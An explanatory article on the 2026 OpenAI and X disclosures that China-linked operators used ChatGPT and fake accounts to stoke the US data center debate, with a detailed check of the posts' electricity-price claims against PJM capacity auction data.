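# China-linked ChatGPT accounts and the US data center debate: the 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and X

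## The data center dispute and how covert influence operations work

In 2026 OpenAI and the social network X said that people in China had used fake social media accounts to join the American debate over AI data centers. On 10 June OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts (groups it judges to belong together) that likely originated in China. One cluster produced posts and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, and the other produced attacks on US tariffs and technology policy. On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, meaning accounts that misrepresent who runs them or why. Nitzberg reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026) that 200 of these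 had posted about American AI and energy policy. OpenAI found that most of the posts it traced got little or no engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, found that at least 59 of the accounts X found had no engagement, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (2026).

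Both disclosures came well after the activity they described. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) dated the activity in OpenAI's report to late 2025 and early 2026, and the data center posts that Linvill recovered all date from January. By the time X published its disclosure seven months later, protests against data centers had reached 42 states.

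### What the dispute is about

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers with specialised chips that train AI models and process users' requests. The chips run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which many sites remove with water. The largest sites use as much power as a city.

People who live near a proposed data center worry that their electricity bills will rise, because new demand can push up the price of power for everyone on the same grid and utilities may spread the cost of new lines and power plants across all their customers. They also worry that the grid will run short on the hottest and coldest days, and that the site will take water and farmland. In Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott froze data center construction in August 2026, TNW reported that the power demand under consideration was five times what the state can currently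 supply. Requests for power usually overstate what developers will build, since a developer may apply in several places for one project, but utilities still have to plan for them.

Most Americans oppose a new data center in their own area, according to surveys, and the opposition crosses party lines. Supporters include developers, technology companies, and officials who want the tax revenue or see data centers as part of a race with China. OpenAI is among the supporters, and its June report calls AI infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership. OpenAI needs data centers for its products, as do the companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. Both OpenAI and X therefore have a stake in the dispute, though that doesn't make their findings wrong.

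### What makes an influence operation covert

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition that includes people who hide what they intend. Neither definition requires that the message be false, that a government ordered the operation, or that anyone believed the message. Each of those claims needs separate evidence.

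Suppose a regional newspaper accurately reports that the price in the latest capacity auction has hit its ceiling, partly because of demand from data centers. In these auctions, a grid operator pays power suppliers in advance to be available in a future year. A woman in Ohio posts the link with a complaint about the electricity bill she has just opened. China Daily, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state, posts it under its own name. An account with the name and photograph of an Ohio mother also posts it, but the person running the account works in an office in China and manages thirty such accounts. This example is invented, but the accounts that OpenAI traced did post links to genuine news stories about capacity auctions.

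The story is equally true in all three posts, but readers learn different things from who posted it. The resident's post is evidence that one more neighbor is angry. China Daily's post is evidence that a Chinese state newspaper wants Americans to read the story, and readers can discount it for that reason. The fake mother's post looks like evidence of another angry neighbor, but she does not exist. Thirty such posts can make a view seem more common than it is and distort local politics, where a few dozen people can fill a hearing.

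Fact-checkers therefore have little to work with, because the link checks out. Any proof of deception has to come from the accounts: who logs in, from where, in what language, and alongside which other accounts. Unmasking the fake mother also doesn't settle whether data centers raise bills. X seems to have accepted this in August. According to TNW, it described the debate as legitimate and did not call any of the posts' claims false, but objected that the accounts had broken its rules on authenticity.

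Open state media differ from covert operations because readers can see who owns them. John Moolenaar, a member of the House Select Committee on China, made a similar distinction in response to OpenAI's report. In a statement that appeared in The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*, he said that Chinese state media had openly tried to divide Americans over data centers in English-language articles, while others in China were using "more disguised methods".

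Ordinary spam also comes from fake accounts in bulk, but spammers want clicks or payments and don't care what people think about power prices. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because influence accounts often post spam as padding. Lobbyists are paid to change minds, but American law requires them to register and name their clients. A company that secretly funds a fake residents' group is engaging in covert influence, whatever its nationality. A resident who repeats a claim that began with a fake account still holds a sincere opinion, even if it is mistaken.

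Covert influence operators like to join existing disputes. Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's June report, described the data center posts to reporters as a foreign operation "jumping onto the bandwagon of a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate", CyberScoop reported. Joining a real argument helps the fake accounts blend in. It also makes their effect hard to isolate, because opposition was already growing and would have kept growing without them.

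### The chain of work, and where a chatbot enters it

An influence operation usually involves planning, writing, posting and amplifying content, then reporting the results to a client or superior. A chatbot can help at every stage, though much more at some than at others.

During planning, the team chooses its targets, arguments, platforms and personas (the invented identities its accounts will present). Operators have used ChatGPT for this stage much as they would use a search engine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a China-linked operation whose members asked for lists of loosely regulated forums, for common Tibetan names and for advice on starting a TikTok challenge. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT made this work more convenient but did not necessarily give them any new ability.

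Chatbots' benefit to covert operations is clearest in writing. A team that works in Chinese or Russian may need hundreds of short comments in idiomatic English, and before chatbots it had to hire fluent writers or accept clumsy translation. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in August 2026, the operators prompted in Russian, asked mostly for English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. The website they were promoting had no such help from ChatGPT, and one of its articles called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

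An influence operation needs accounts to post from, and a chatbot can't supply them. Someone has to create or buy the accounts, give them photographs and a history, disguise where they log in from, and replace them when the platform suspends them. ChatGPT can write scripts that speed up clerical tasks such as logging in to many accounts or sorting usernames into a spreadsheet.

The next stage is amplification, because a new account has no followers and almost no one sees its posts unless something spreads them. Operators make their accounts like, repost and answer one another, hoping that a platform's ranking system will promote a post or that a real user with a following will share it. One operator in the 2025 case posted criticism of Hong Kong's democracy activists from one account, then had ChatGPT write a reply defending the activists for another account to post. Good writing does little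 to help an operation that is stuck at this stage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, examined AI-written posts from a single Russian batch and found that some had drawn tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The most likely explanation was that some of the accounts posting them were more popular than others.

Operators use ChatGPT for internal reports, as other office workers do. Members of both June clusters asked it to edit work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, has a section on internal reporting for each of its two cases, one Russian and one Iranian. These drafts are often the best evidence investigators have, because a status report can describe staffing, targets and tactics that no public post would reveal. But the operators who write them have every reason to exaggerate.

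People still do much of the work in influence operations. The Russian operation in that October report ran a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently believed in it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the center published was those employees' own research rather than AI text.

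The division of labor also keeps anyone outside the operation from seeing all of it. OpenAI sees prompts and drafts but has to search the public internet to find where the drafts ended up. X sees accounts, logins and view counts, but ordinarily can't tell which tool was used to write a post.

### Spamouflage and OpenAI's earlier China cases

The best-known Chinese operation of this kind is Spamouflage, also called DRAGONBRIDGE. The research company Graphika gave it that name in 2019 because it hid political posts among spam. In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. That year the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts, among other methods, to harass dissidents living abroad. OpenAI first wrote about Spamouflage's use of ChatGPT in May 2024.

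OpenAI recounted in June that Spamouflage accounts attacked the company Lynas Rare Earths in 2022 over its plan for a processing plant in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates the market. The network then targeted a Canadian company, Appia, and an American one, USA Rare Earth, after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the security company Mandiant both judged that the aim was to damage competitors of China's industry. OpenAI compared the episode to false claims about its own handling of user data, but the episode is arguably closer to the data center posts, because in both cases accounts with hidden owners objected to an industrial project in the United States that China had reasons to dislike. The resemblance makes a motive plausible, but it does not show that the same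 people were involved, and OpenAI did not attribute either June cluster to Spamouflage.

The China-linked operation in OpenAI's October 2025 report was "Nine-emdash Line". OpenAI took the name from the nine-dash line, the boundary of China's claims in the South China Sea, and from the long dashes that ChatGPT had left in the posts. The operation's accounts accused Vietnam of environmental damage in those waters, accused the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of using drugs, and disparaged Hong Kong activists. A smaller share of the output dealt with American politics. OpenAI found some resemblance to Spamouflage but no technical link. Most posts got little or no engagement, and often the only replies came from the network's other accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the network still active on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

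The February 2026 case is based on one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia and who soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan had six parts, including fake complaints from supposed foreign residents, posts about the cost of living, and anger over US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI could tell that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators then searched for a rare Japanese hashtag from the report and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, attached to memes that matched the plan.

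That match matters because much else in the case depends on the user's word. The user wrote of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and more than 100 tactics that included forged documents and false reports to get dissidents suspended. OpenAI could confirm some of this from public traces but said it could neither prove nor disprove the rest. Even the user's own figures suggest little persuasion. One update counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 3 in 1,000, got more than 300 shares or comments. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had single-digit view counts. The harassment may have done more harm, because a campaign against one person doesn't need a large audience to hurt. The user's reports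 claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up.

According to the same user, the provincial teams had experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. It is therefore a little odd that the operators of the June clusters used ChatGPT to write about American AI. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so they had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI said it could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Teams that used only Chinese models would have left no prompts in OpenAI's records, so its published cases can't show how much of this work goes on.

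## OpenAI's records of the accounts that wrote about data centers

The people behind the Data Center Bandwagon cluster typed their instructions into ChatGPT, so OpenAI could read the work in progress. OpenAI has its users' requests, the files they uploaded and the answers they got, and it can compare these with public posts. Outside researchers usually have only the finished posts, so they look for accounts that behave alike and infer that the same people run them.

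A matching cartoon is stronger evidence than a matching one-line complaint about power bills, because two people are unlikely to draw the same cartoon by chance, while anyone could have written the complaint. Operators also edit ChatGPT's output. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina published an article nearly identical to ChatGPT's draft, but with the long dashes removed. Even an exact match doesn't show how the text got from the chat to the account that posted it. OpenAI found word-for-word copies of one Russian user's comments on X and Telegram but could not confirm how they had got there. In June, OpenAI called the X accounts that posted the data center material "likely inauthentic". X holds the login records that could confirm whether they were.

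In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta draws on years of studying platform takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory to explain what a company's records can establish. Twitter might conclude from login patterns and device data that a network was operating from China, but those records did not always show who ran it, whether the government directed it, what it was for, or whether it achieved anything. Prompts help show a network's purpose, because a user who wants a usable post has to explain what it should argue and who should seem to be writing it. They help much less in showing whether anyone read the result.

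### From a newspaper story to a post on X

The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and repeatedly asked for answers in English or Chinese. OpenAI judged that they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds when writing for American readers.

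OpenAI's most detailed example involves a genuine regional newspaper story about prices in a grid operator's capacity auction. The people running the accounts asked ChatGPT to turn the story into comic strips. They also asked for short comments arguing, as many Americans already were, that rising peak demand was pushing up capacity prices, that the new demand came from data centers and AI applications, and that ordinary households would eventually pay for it.

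OpenAI did not name the newspaper or the grid operator. But TNW reported that several of the posts Linvill later recovered linked to local coverage of the 2027/2028 auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Other posts included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

A newspaper story about a capacity auction had practical advantages for a team in China. The reporter had already done the research, the link was real, and a fake American persona could use the story as a reason to complain that week. The subject was still an odd one for propaganda, because most people who pay for capacity auctions through their bills have never heard of them, and the results are reported in dollars per megawatt-day. The cartoon made the point for readers who would never open the link.

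The team also gave ChatGPT generic images of the electricity market and had it add text about ordinary people subsidising AI infrastructure. OpenAI published one original image of a data center next to the edited version that an account had posted on X.

The finished comments and images appeared on X with links to real news stories and hashtags including #capacityauction, #datacentersuccess and #datacenters. These were poor choices for reaching angry ratepayers, since the first is a trade term and the second sounds like industry promotion. OpenAI did not say whether the operators or ChatGPT came up with them. Rare hashtags are useful to investigators because few unrelated posts contain them. Linvill searched for #capacityauction in a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts. OpenAI had found the campaign against Takaichi in much the same way, through a rare Japanese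 hashtag.

An OpenAI official told reporters that this appeared to be the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models in the data center debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. An earlier campaign could have used another company's model or no model at all.

### The other audience: Chinese people abroad

The operators of the same accounts also targeted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, who became famous in 2022 for sharing protest videos that censors in China were deleting. They asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about him, then for short insulting comments to direct at his team's X account, @whyyoutouzhele. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li. OpenAI said the operators also tried to harass other political commentators, naming Lu Yiheng,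 Xu Chi and the person or people behind the X account @SydneyDaddy1. It did not say whether ChatGPT refused requests about them.

The police-linked user in OpenAI's February report had also described efforts to harass Li. OpenAI found an X account that replied nine times to one of Li's posts in January 2025, insulting him and accusing him of spying for foreigners. The account was then inactive until November, when it started attacking Takaichi. The shared target makes a purely commercial explanation of the data center posts less plausible, since someone who only wanted clicks from Americans worried about their bills would have no reason to insult Li. It doesn't show that the police-linked user and the data center team worked together.

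ChatGPT's refusals can be explained by how much a single request reveals. An insult to a named man is recognisable from the words alone, but a resident, journalist or student might ask for a comment about capacity prices and household bills. The deception comes later, when an account with a false identity posts the comment. ChatGPT evidently wrote the data center comments, since OpenAI found them online, and OpenAI reported no refusals in that part of the work. The warning signs were in the rest of the record: the invented Americans, the requests to automate logins and the reports on running fake accounts. OpenAI could act on that wider record by banning the users.

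A refusal also doesn't stop an operator from writing the insult by hand or with another model, and OpenAI did not say whether the attacks on Li appeared anyway.

The operators wanted a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise America and expose its "dark side". They asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber encouraging the former officer to talk about the failures of US policy, posing as Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. OpenAI considered this an apparently new tactic. Its detailed list of personas comes from this part of the work. For the data center posts, OpenAI described only "Americans from a variety of backgrounds", though news coverage can give the impression that the fake mothers and students were complaining about electricity.

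The idea was cleverer than the cartoons. If the officer had responded to what looked like requests from fellow immigrants, a real person would have sincerely criticised the United States to viewers who already trusted the channel, and the team would not have needed its own followers. The campaign against Takaichi may have tried something similar, since its status report claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI did not say whether the team sent its messages to the YouTuber, or whether the YouTuber or the officer ever replied.

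### Office work and the plan for Facebook

Many of the team's requests were routine. It asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. It also pasted in text and had ChatGPT extract the usernames, put X or YouTube links in front of them, remove hyperlinks and arrange the results for a worksheet. The worksheet may have been a list of accounts to target or a record of work for a supervisor, but OpenAI did not say which.

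The operators also asked ChatGPT to generate, polish and edit work reports. The stated aims were to build credible accounts that would last, make attractive content that would reach more people in the target regions, and anticipate how platforms enforce their rules. The team uploaded a separate report on its strategies for influencing public opinion and setting up accounts that platforms would not detect.

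One of the work reports proposed creating Facebook personas that seemed trustworthy and had ordinary daily lives, and establishing each account with posts about lifestyle, current affairs and professional topics. The accounts would then interact with one another so that their messages seemed to spread naturally. The writers had studied Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags, recommendation system, advertising tools and procedures for reporting abuse. They planned to combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements and to keep testing which topics, formats and audiences worked best. They also discussed how to hide the connections between the accounts from Facebook and how to continue if it suspended some of them.

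Parts of this would fit in any marketing agency's proposal, but the parts about concealment are the best evidence in the case that the team knew it was breaking the platforms' rules. OpenAI took the Facebook report as a sign of a more sophisticated workflow, but it is evidence only of a sophisticated plan. OpenAI published no Facebook posts by this team and did not say whether the team had bought any advertisements, although Meta could check its own payment records.

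The activity outsiders have seen on X looks very different from the plan. TNW reported that the accounts Linvill found had each posted only two or three times before X suspended them, which left no time to establish a lifestyle for each account. The slower work of building personas may have been happening on Facebook, or the report may have described what a manager or client wanted to hear.

OpenAI had described similar paperwork a year earlier. One Chinese operation used ChatGPT to create internal documents, and another used it to create marketing materials promoting its work, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In the Argentine case, a ChatGPT user in Pakistan pasted in instructions requiring 20 posts a day from every fake account and daily progress updates. Managers can check whether staff have met a posting quota without knowing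 whether anyone read the posts, which may help explain why so many operations keep producing posts that nobody answers.

### What ChatGPT added

The team used ChatGPT to write idiomatic English on a technical American subject and to make cartoons that would otherwise have required an illustrator. It also used ChatGPT for some clerical work and to tidy up reports. This saved the team work, but how much depends on how much it produced and what else it could have used.

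Linvill's count of 90 posts is the only public one. A fluent writer could produce 90 short comments in a day or two, though the cartoons would take longer. ChatGPT therefore saved the company a modest amount in wages if those posts were most of its output, and more if they were a small fraction.

One of the Takaichi campaign's accounts, on the art site Pixiv, posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and OpenAI judged that its own models had probably not made them. A team that lost access to ChatGPT could therefore get pictures elsewhere, and it could use any of several Chinese models to write a two-sentence complaint in English.

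The audience for a tweet written with ChatGPT depended heavily on the account that posted it, as the uneven Russian batch in OpenAI's February report shows. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 700. This was not a controlled experiment, because the tweets had different wording and the accounts surely differed in more than size.

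The data center posts came from accounts at the bottom of that range, or below it. Linvill thought X had probably suspended the accounts he found before they could gain a following. The Facebook plan was to build up personas slowly and buy advertisements, which suggests that at least one person on the team knew the accounts needed an audience first.

### Why they used an American model

OpenAI called it ironic that both June clusters had used American AI to write about American AI, but could not say why they had done so. That choice exposed the operators' instructions, drafts and notes on avoiding detection to an American company.

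The staff may have used ChatGPT because it wrote better English or drew better comics than the other models available to them, or because they were used to it. A private contractor may also have lacked the locally run models that police teams reportedly had. OpenAI's published evidence doesn't favor any of these explanations over the others.

The data center operators may have used ChatGPT alongside other AI models. In another Russian case from OpenAI's February report, the user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to give to Google's Gemini, then asked ChatGPT to modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made.

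### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned in this cluster, how many prompts they had sent, or how many posts it had traced. It published screenshots and a few hashtags, but no list of the X accounts. Its June report also had no dates for the cluster's activity, which Reuters and TechSpot put between late 2025 and early 2026.

These gaps make it hard to judge how serious the operation was. OpenAI said that the team "primarily" targeted Americans, but without numbers, readers can't tell whether it spent months or a few afternoons on data centers. They also can't work out what share of the drafts went online, or how often ChatGPT refused. OpenAI can count such things, as it did with the six tweets out of seven. Companies often withhold details to protect their detection methods or their users' privacy, but OpenAI gave no reason here, and publishing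 the total number of posts would seem to endanger neither.

Outside researchers used to get much more data. DiResta recalls that in October 2022 Twitter gave a group of them six data sets from networks it had connected to China and Iran, 705,864 tweets in all, which they could count themselves. For the data center posts, researchers have had to rely on archives. Linvill's 90 posts are only those with one hashtag that the Clemson archive happened to keep, and his count can't show which of them ChatGPT wrote.

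## The posts' claims about electricity prices, checked against the evidence

Together, the posts and cartoons argued that data centers raise peak demand for electricity, that this raises capacity prices, that households end up paying, and that data center operators get rich at their expense. Several posts linked to news about an auction held by PJM, so PJM's region is the fairest place to test these claims. The first two claims are true there. The third is true but simplified, because fuel and other costs have also pushed bills up. The fourth is unsupported, since the extra money goes to the owners of power plants.

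### How PJM sets a capacity price

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in the worst few hours of the year, and some of those plants hardly run the rest of the time. Capacity payments help keep those plants available. PJM holds a main capacity auction for each "delivery year", which runs from 1 June to 31 May. PJM aims to hold these auctions three years ahead but has fallen behind, so the one for 2027/2028 took place in December 2025, about 18 months ahead.

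The first step is a forecast of peak demand. *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results* (Langbein, 2025) gives this as 164,579 megawatts for 2027/2028. PJM adds a reserve, in this case 20%, for breakdowns and forecasting errors. It also credits each plant with only the share of its capacity that it expects to be able to rely on when the system is most at risk, which averages about 77%. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.772 gives about 0.926, and multiplying that by the forecast gives roughly 152,400 megawatts, the amount of discounted capacity PJM needed.

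Plant owners then offer their capacity at a price, as do businesses that agree to cut their electricity use when asked. PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest price and compares them with a demand curve, which sets a higher price the further supply falls short of the target. Every successful seller receives the price at which the two meet, including those that would have accepted much less. A modest increase in demand can therefore cost a lot, because it can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

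The December 2025 auction did not attract enough offers to meet the target. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives the total as 145,777 megawatts, including capacity that some utilities had arranged outside the auction. That was 6,623 megawatts below the target and left a reserve of 14.8%. The price reached the cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day that PJM had agreed with Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. PJM's simulation of the same auction without the cap produced a price of $529.80.

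PJM's standard allows for one shortage event in ten years. Missing the reserve target raises the risk above that level, but it doesn't mean there will be blackouts in 2027.

### From the auction to a January bill

At $333.44 per megawatt-day, a megawatt costs about $121,700 a year, or $122 per kilowatt. A home that draws 3 kilowatts when demand on the whole system peaks, perhaps on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on, would therefore account for about $365 a year, or $30 a month.

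This is a rough figure. Applying PJM's factor of 0.926 lowers it to about $338. Many utilities also own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't pay the auction price for all the capacity they need. State regulators decide how a utility divides its costs among homes, shops and factories. Households usually pay for capacity through the price of each kilowatt-hour rather than a separate charge.

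The table applies the same simple calculation to five auctions, using PJM's main regional price. The last row uses the auction results PJM (2026) announced in July.

| Delivery year | When customers pay | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost for a home drawing 3 kW at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | June 2024 to May 2025 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025/2026 | June 2025 to May 2026 | $269.92 | $296 |
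| 2026/2027 | June 2026 to May 2027 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/2028 | June 2027 to May 2028 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/2029 | June 2028 to May 2029 | $325.00 | $356 |

The 2027/2028 auction in the posts' links set a price that doesn't apply until June 2027, so it can't have affected household bills received in January 2026, when the posts appeared. The price was also only 1.3% higher than in the previous auction, which had also hit the cap.

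The posts cited the wrong auction, but the families in their cartoons did have reason to complain. The 2025/2026 price was in force that January, and at that price the home in the table paid about $25 a month for capacity. A year earlier, it had paid less than $3 a month.

The jump between the first two rows is slightly misleading, because PJM changed how it credits power plants in 2025/2026, so a megawatt of capacity is not quite comparable across the two years. The auction's total value rose less steeply than the price, from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, even though the later auction covered a larger area.

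### How much of the increase comes from data centers

PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2027/2028 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than for 2026/2027, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of those megawatts to data centers. PJM's capacity target rose by 6,295 megawatts. The higher forecast accounted for about three quarters of that increase, and PJM's decision to hold a larger reserve accounted for most of the rest. Sellers offered only 956 megawatts more than in the previous auction. Stu Bresler, a PJM executive, said the result left no doubt that "data centers' demand for electricity continues to far outstrip new supply".

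The posts' first claim therefore holds, though PJM's figure covers all data centers, including those used for streaming and cloud storage, while the posts singled out AI. The figure is also a forecast, and many of the data centers it counts did not yet exist. Some may never open, in which case customers will have paid to reserve power for them unnecessarily.

The forecasts were still in dispute in November 2026, when state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

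The market monitor is Monitoring Analytics, a company that checks PJM's markets for abuse and is independent of PJM's management and the firms that trade there. It estimates data centers' effect on an auction by comparing the actual cost with what the auction would have cost had PJM left data centers out of its forecast. For 2027/2028, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) put the difference at $6.5 billion. That is 40% of the $16.4 billion total, and it increased the auction's cost by 65.5%; both percentages circulate. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for data centers not yet built.

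The monitor's estimate is higher for the price on bills in January 2026. The monitor attributed about two thirds of the cost of the 2025/2026 auction to data centers, and 45% of the cost of the next one, according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025). By the first figure, data centers accounted for about $16 of the $25 a month in the worked example. After the July 2026 auction, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers had added $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46% of the total.

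The fall in the percentage since 2025/2026 doesn't mean data centers have become less important, because once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it further. Monitoring Analytics said the effect in both 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 would have been larger without the cap.

Monitoring Analytics has a position in this dispute, since it wants PJM to make large data centers bring their own new power plants. But a study by the consultancy E3, paid for and reviewed by the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, reached a fairly similar conclusion. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributed about half of the jump in price between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the other half to retiring power plants and changes to the market's rules. The monitor's two thirds is a share of the total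 cost and E3's half is a share of the increase, so the two can't be compared exactly, but E3's finding is hard to dismiss as scaremongering because the data center industry funded the study.

Other analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue that PJM's auction design and its modelling of supply and demand were the main reasons bills in the region rose by about 20%. They estimate that modelling errors alone cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the grid. ITIF, a think tank, likewise says in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that critics of data centers have mistaken a problem with market rules for a problem with demand.

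Both explanations can be right. Suppose new data centers cause a small shortage, and a badly designed auction turns it into a very high price. Either fixing the auction or keeping the data centers off the grid would have prevented most of the increase, so both the auction design and the data centers can fairly be called the main cause. The shares that different analysts assign to each cause therefore don't have to add up to 100%.

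High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, so slow construction is also part of the explanation. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that obstacles outside the market were slowing construction and that uncertainty about data centers and PJM's future rules was discouraging investors. PJM said in December 2025 that about 57,000 megawatts of projects had completed its studies and could go ahead, but that many had stalled over permits, equipment, financing or local opposition.

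The posts' second claim is therefore true of PJM, where demand from data centers raised capacity prices a great deal. It was also a mainstream view when the fake accounts repeated it. On 5 January 2026 the monitor had called data center growth the "primary reason" for high capacity prices.

### What households pay

Capacity is one part of the wholesale cost of power, which is itself one part of a household's bill. The bill also covers local wires and the utility's own expenses. Capacity made up 5.4% of PJM's wholesale costs from January to May 2025 and 22.4% from June to December, after the new capacity price took effect, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

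Even so, energy, meaning the electricity itself, contributed more to the increase that year than capacity did. The wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour rose by $27.15 between 2024 and 2025, to $82.67. Energy accounted for $16.69 of that and capacity for $9.48. Higher fuel costs alone raised the energy price by $9.94, slightly more than the entire increase in capacity costs, so a cartoon that blames only data centers leaves out a major cause.

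From January to July 2026, data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale price, through their effect on capacity costs, according to the monitor's most recent estimate, reported by Utility Dive (2026). A typical American home uses a little under one megawatt-hour a month, so this is roughly $10 a month if the utility passes on the average cost. Homes may pay more, because they tend to use a lot of power at peak times. The estimate leaves out any effect on energy and transmission costs, which Bowring says data centers have also raised.

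The posts went further and said that ordinary people were subsidising AI infrastructure, which may or may not be true depending on what "subsidising" means. Utility economists call it a subsidy when a data center pays less than it costs to serve and other customers cover the difference. Beer and colleagues found no evidence of this in the studies they reviewed. E3's own study for Virginia's legislature found that data centers there had not shifted costs to homes. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, found that each site paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

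But a data center that pays its own bill in full can still raise everyone else's. When its demand pushes up the auction price, other customers pay more for capacity they were already using. Beer and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to rising house prices in a town where demand outpaces supply. The neighbors don't subsidise a newcomer who pays the full asking price, but their rents still go up. The monitor calls the effect on other customers a "massive wealth transfer".

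Someone reading a two-sentence post on X probably takes "subsidising" to mean "paying more because of", and in that sense the claim is true in PJM's region. The evidence doesn't support the stricter sense, that customers are covering part of the data centers' share of the costs. The best argument for the stricter sense is that PJM buys capacity for data centers that don't exist yet, and any that never open will never pay their share.

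### Who gets the money

The cartoons that showed data center operators growing rich while families opened their bills have the weakest support. Higher capacity prices are revenue to suppliers, as Utility Dive (2026) noted. These suppliers are the owners of gas, nuclear and coal plants and the other sellers in the auction. Data center operators buy power and pay for capacity too, so higher capacity prices raise their costs.

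A fairer cartoon would have shown data center operators leaving other customers to pay part of the bill, since the operators benefit when the cost of serving new demand is spread across all customers. In March 2026, two months after the posts, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules, and that PJM would need a separate auction for data centers.

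### Outside PJM's region

The posts' argument is much weaker as a claim about the whole country. Much of what a utility spends on poles, wires and substations stays the same however much power it sells. A large new customer can therefore lower everyone's rates by sharing those fixed costs, as long as the utility has spare capacity or makes the customer pay for anything built to serve it.

State averages are consistent with this. Beer and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Bates White in which Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases, while California and New York had the largest rate increases and falling demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a similar pattern, except in PJM's region, which the posts were about. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that electricity rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data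 center.

Comparisons between states can't establish how data centers affected prices. Developers look for cheap power, so they may have gone to Texas and Virginia because rates were low and stable there. Most of the studies also cover years when the grid had more spare capacity.

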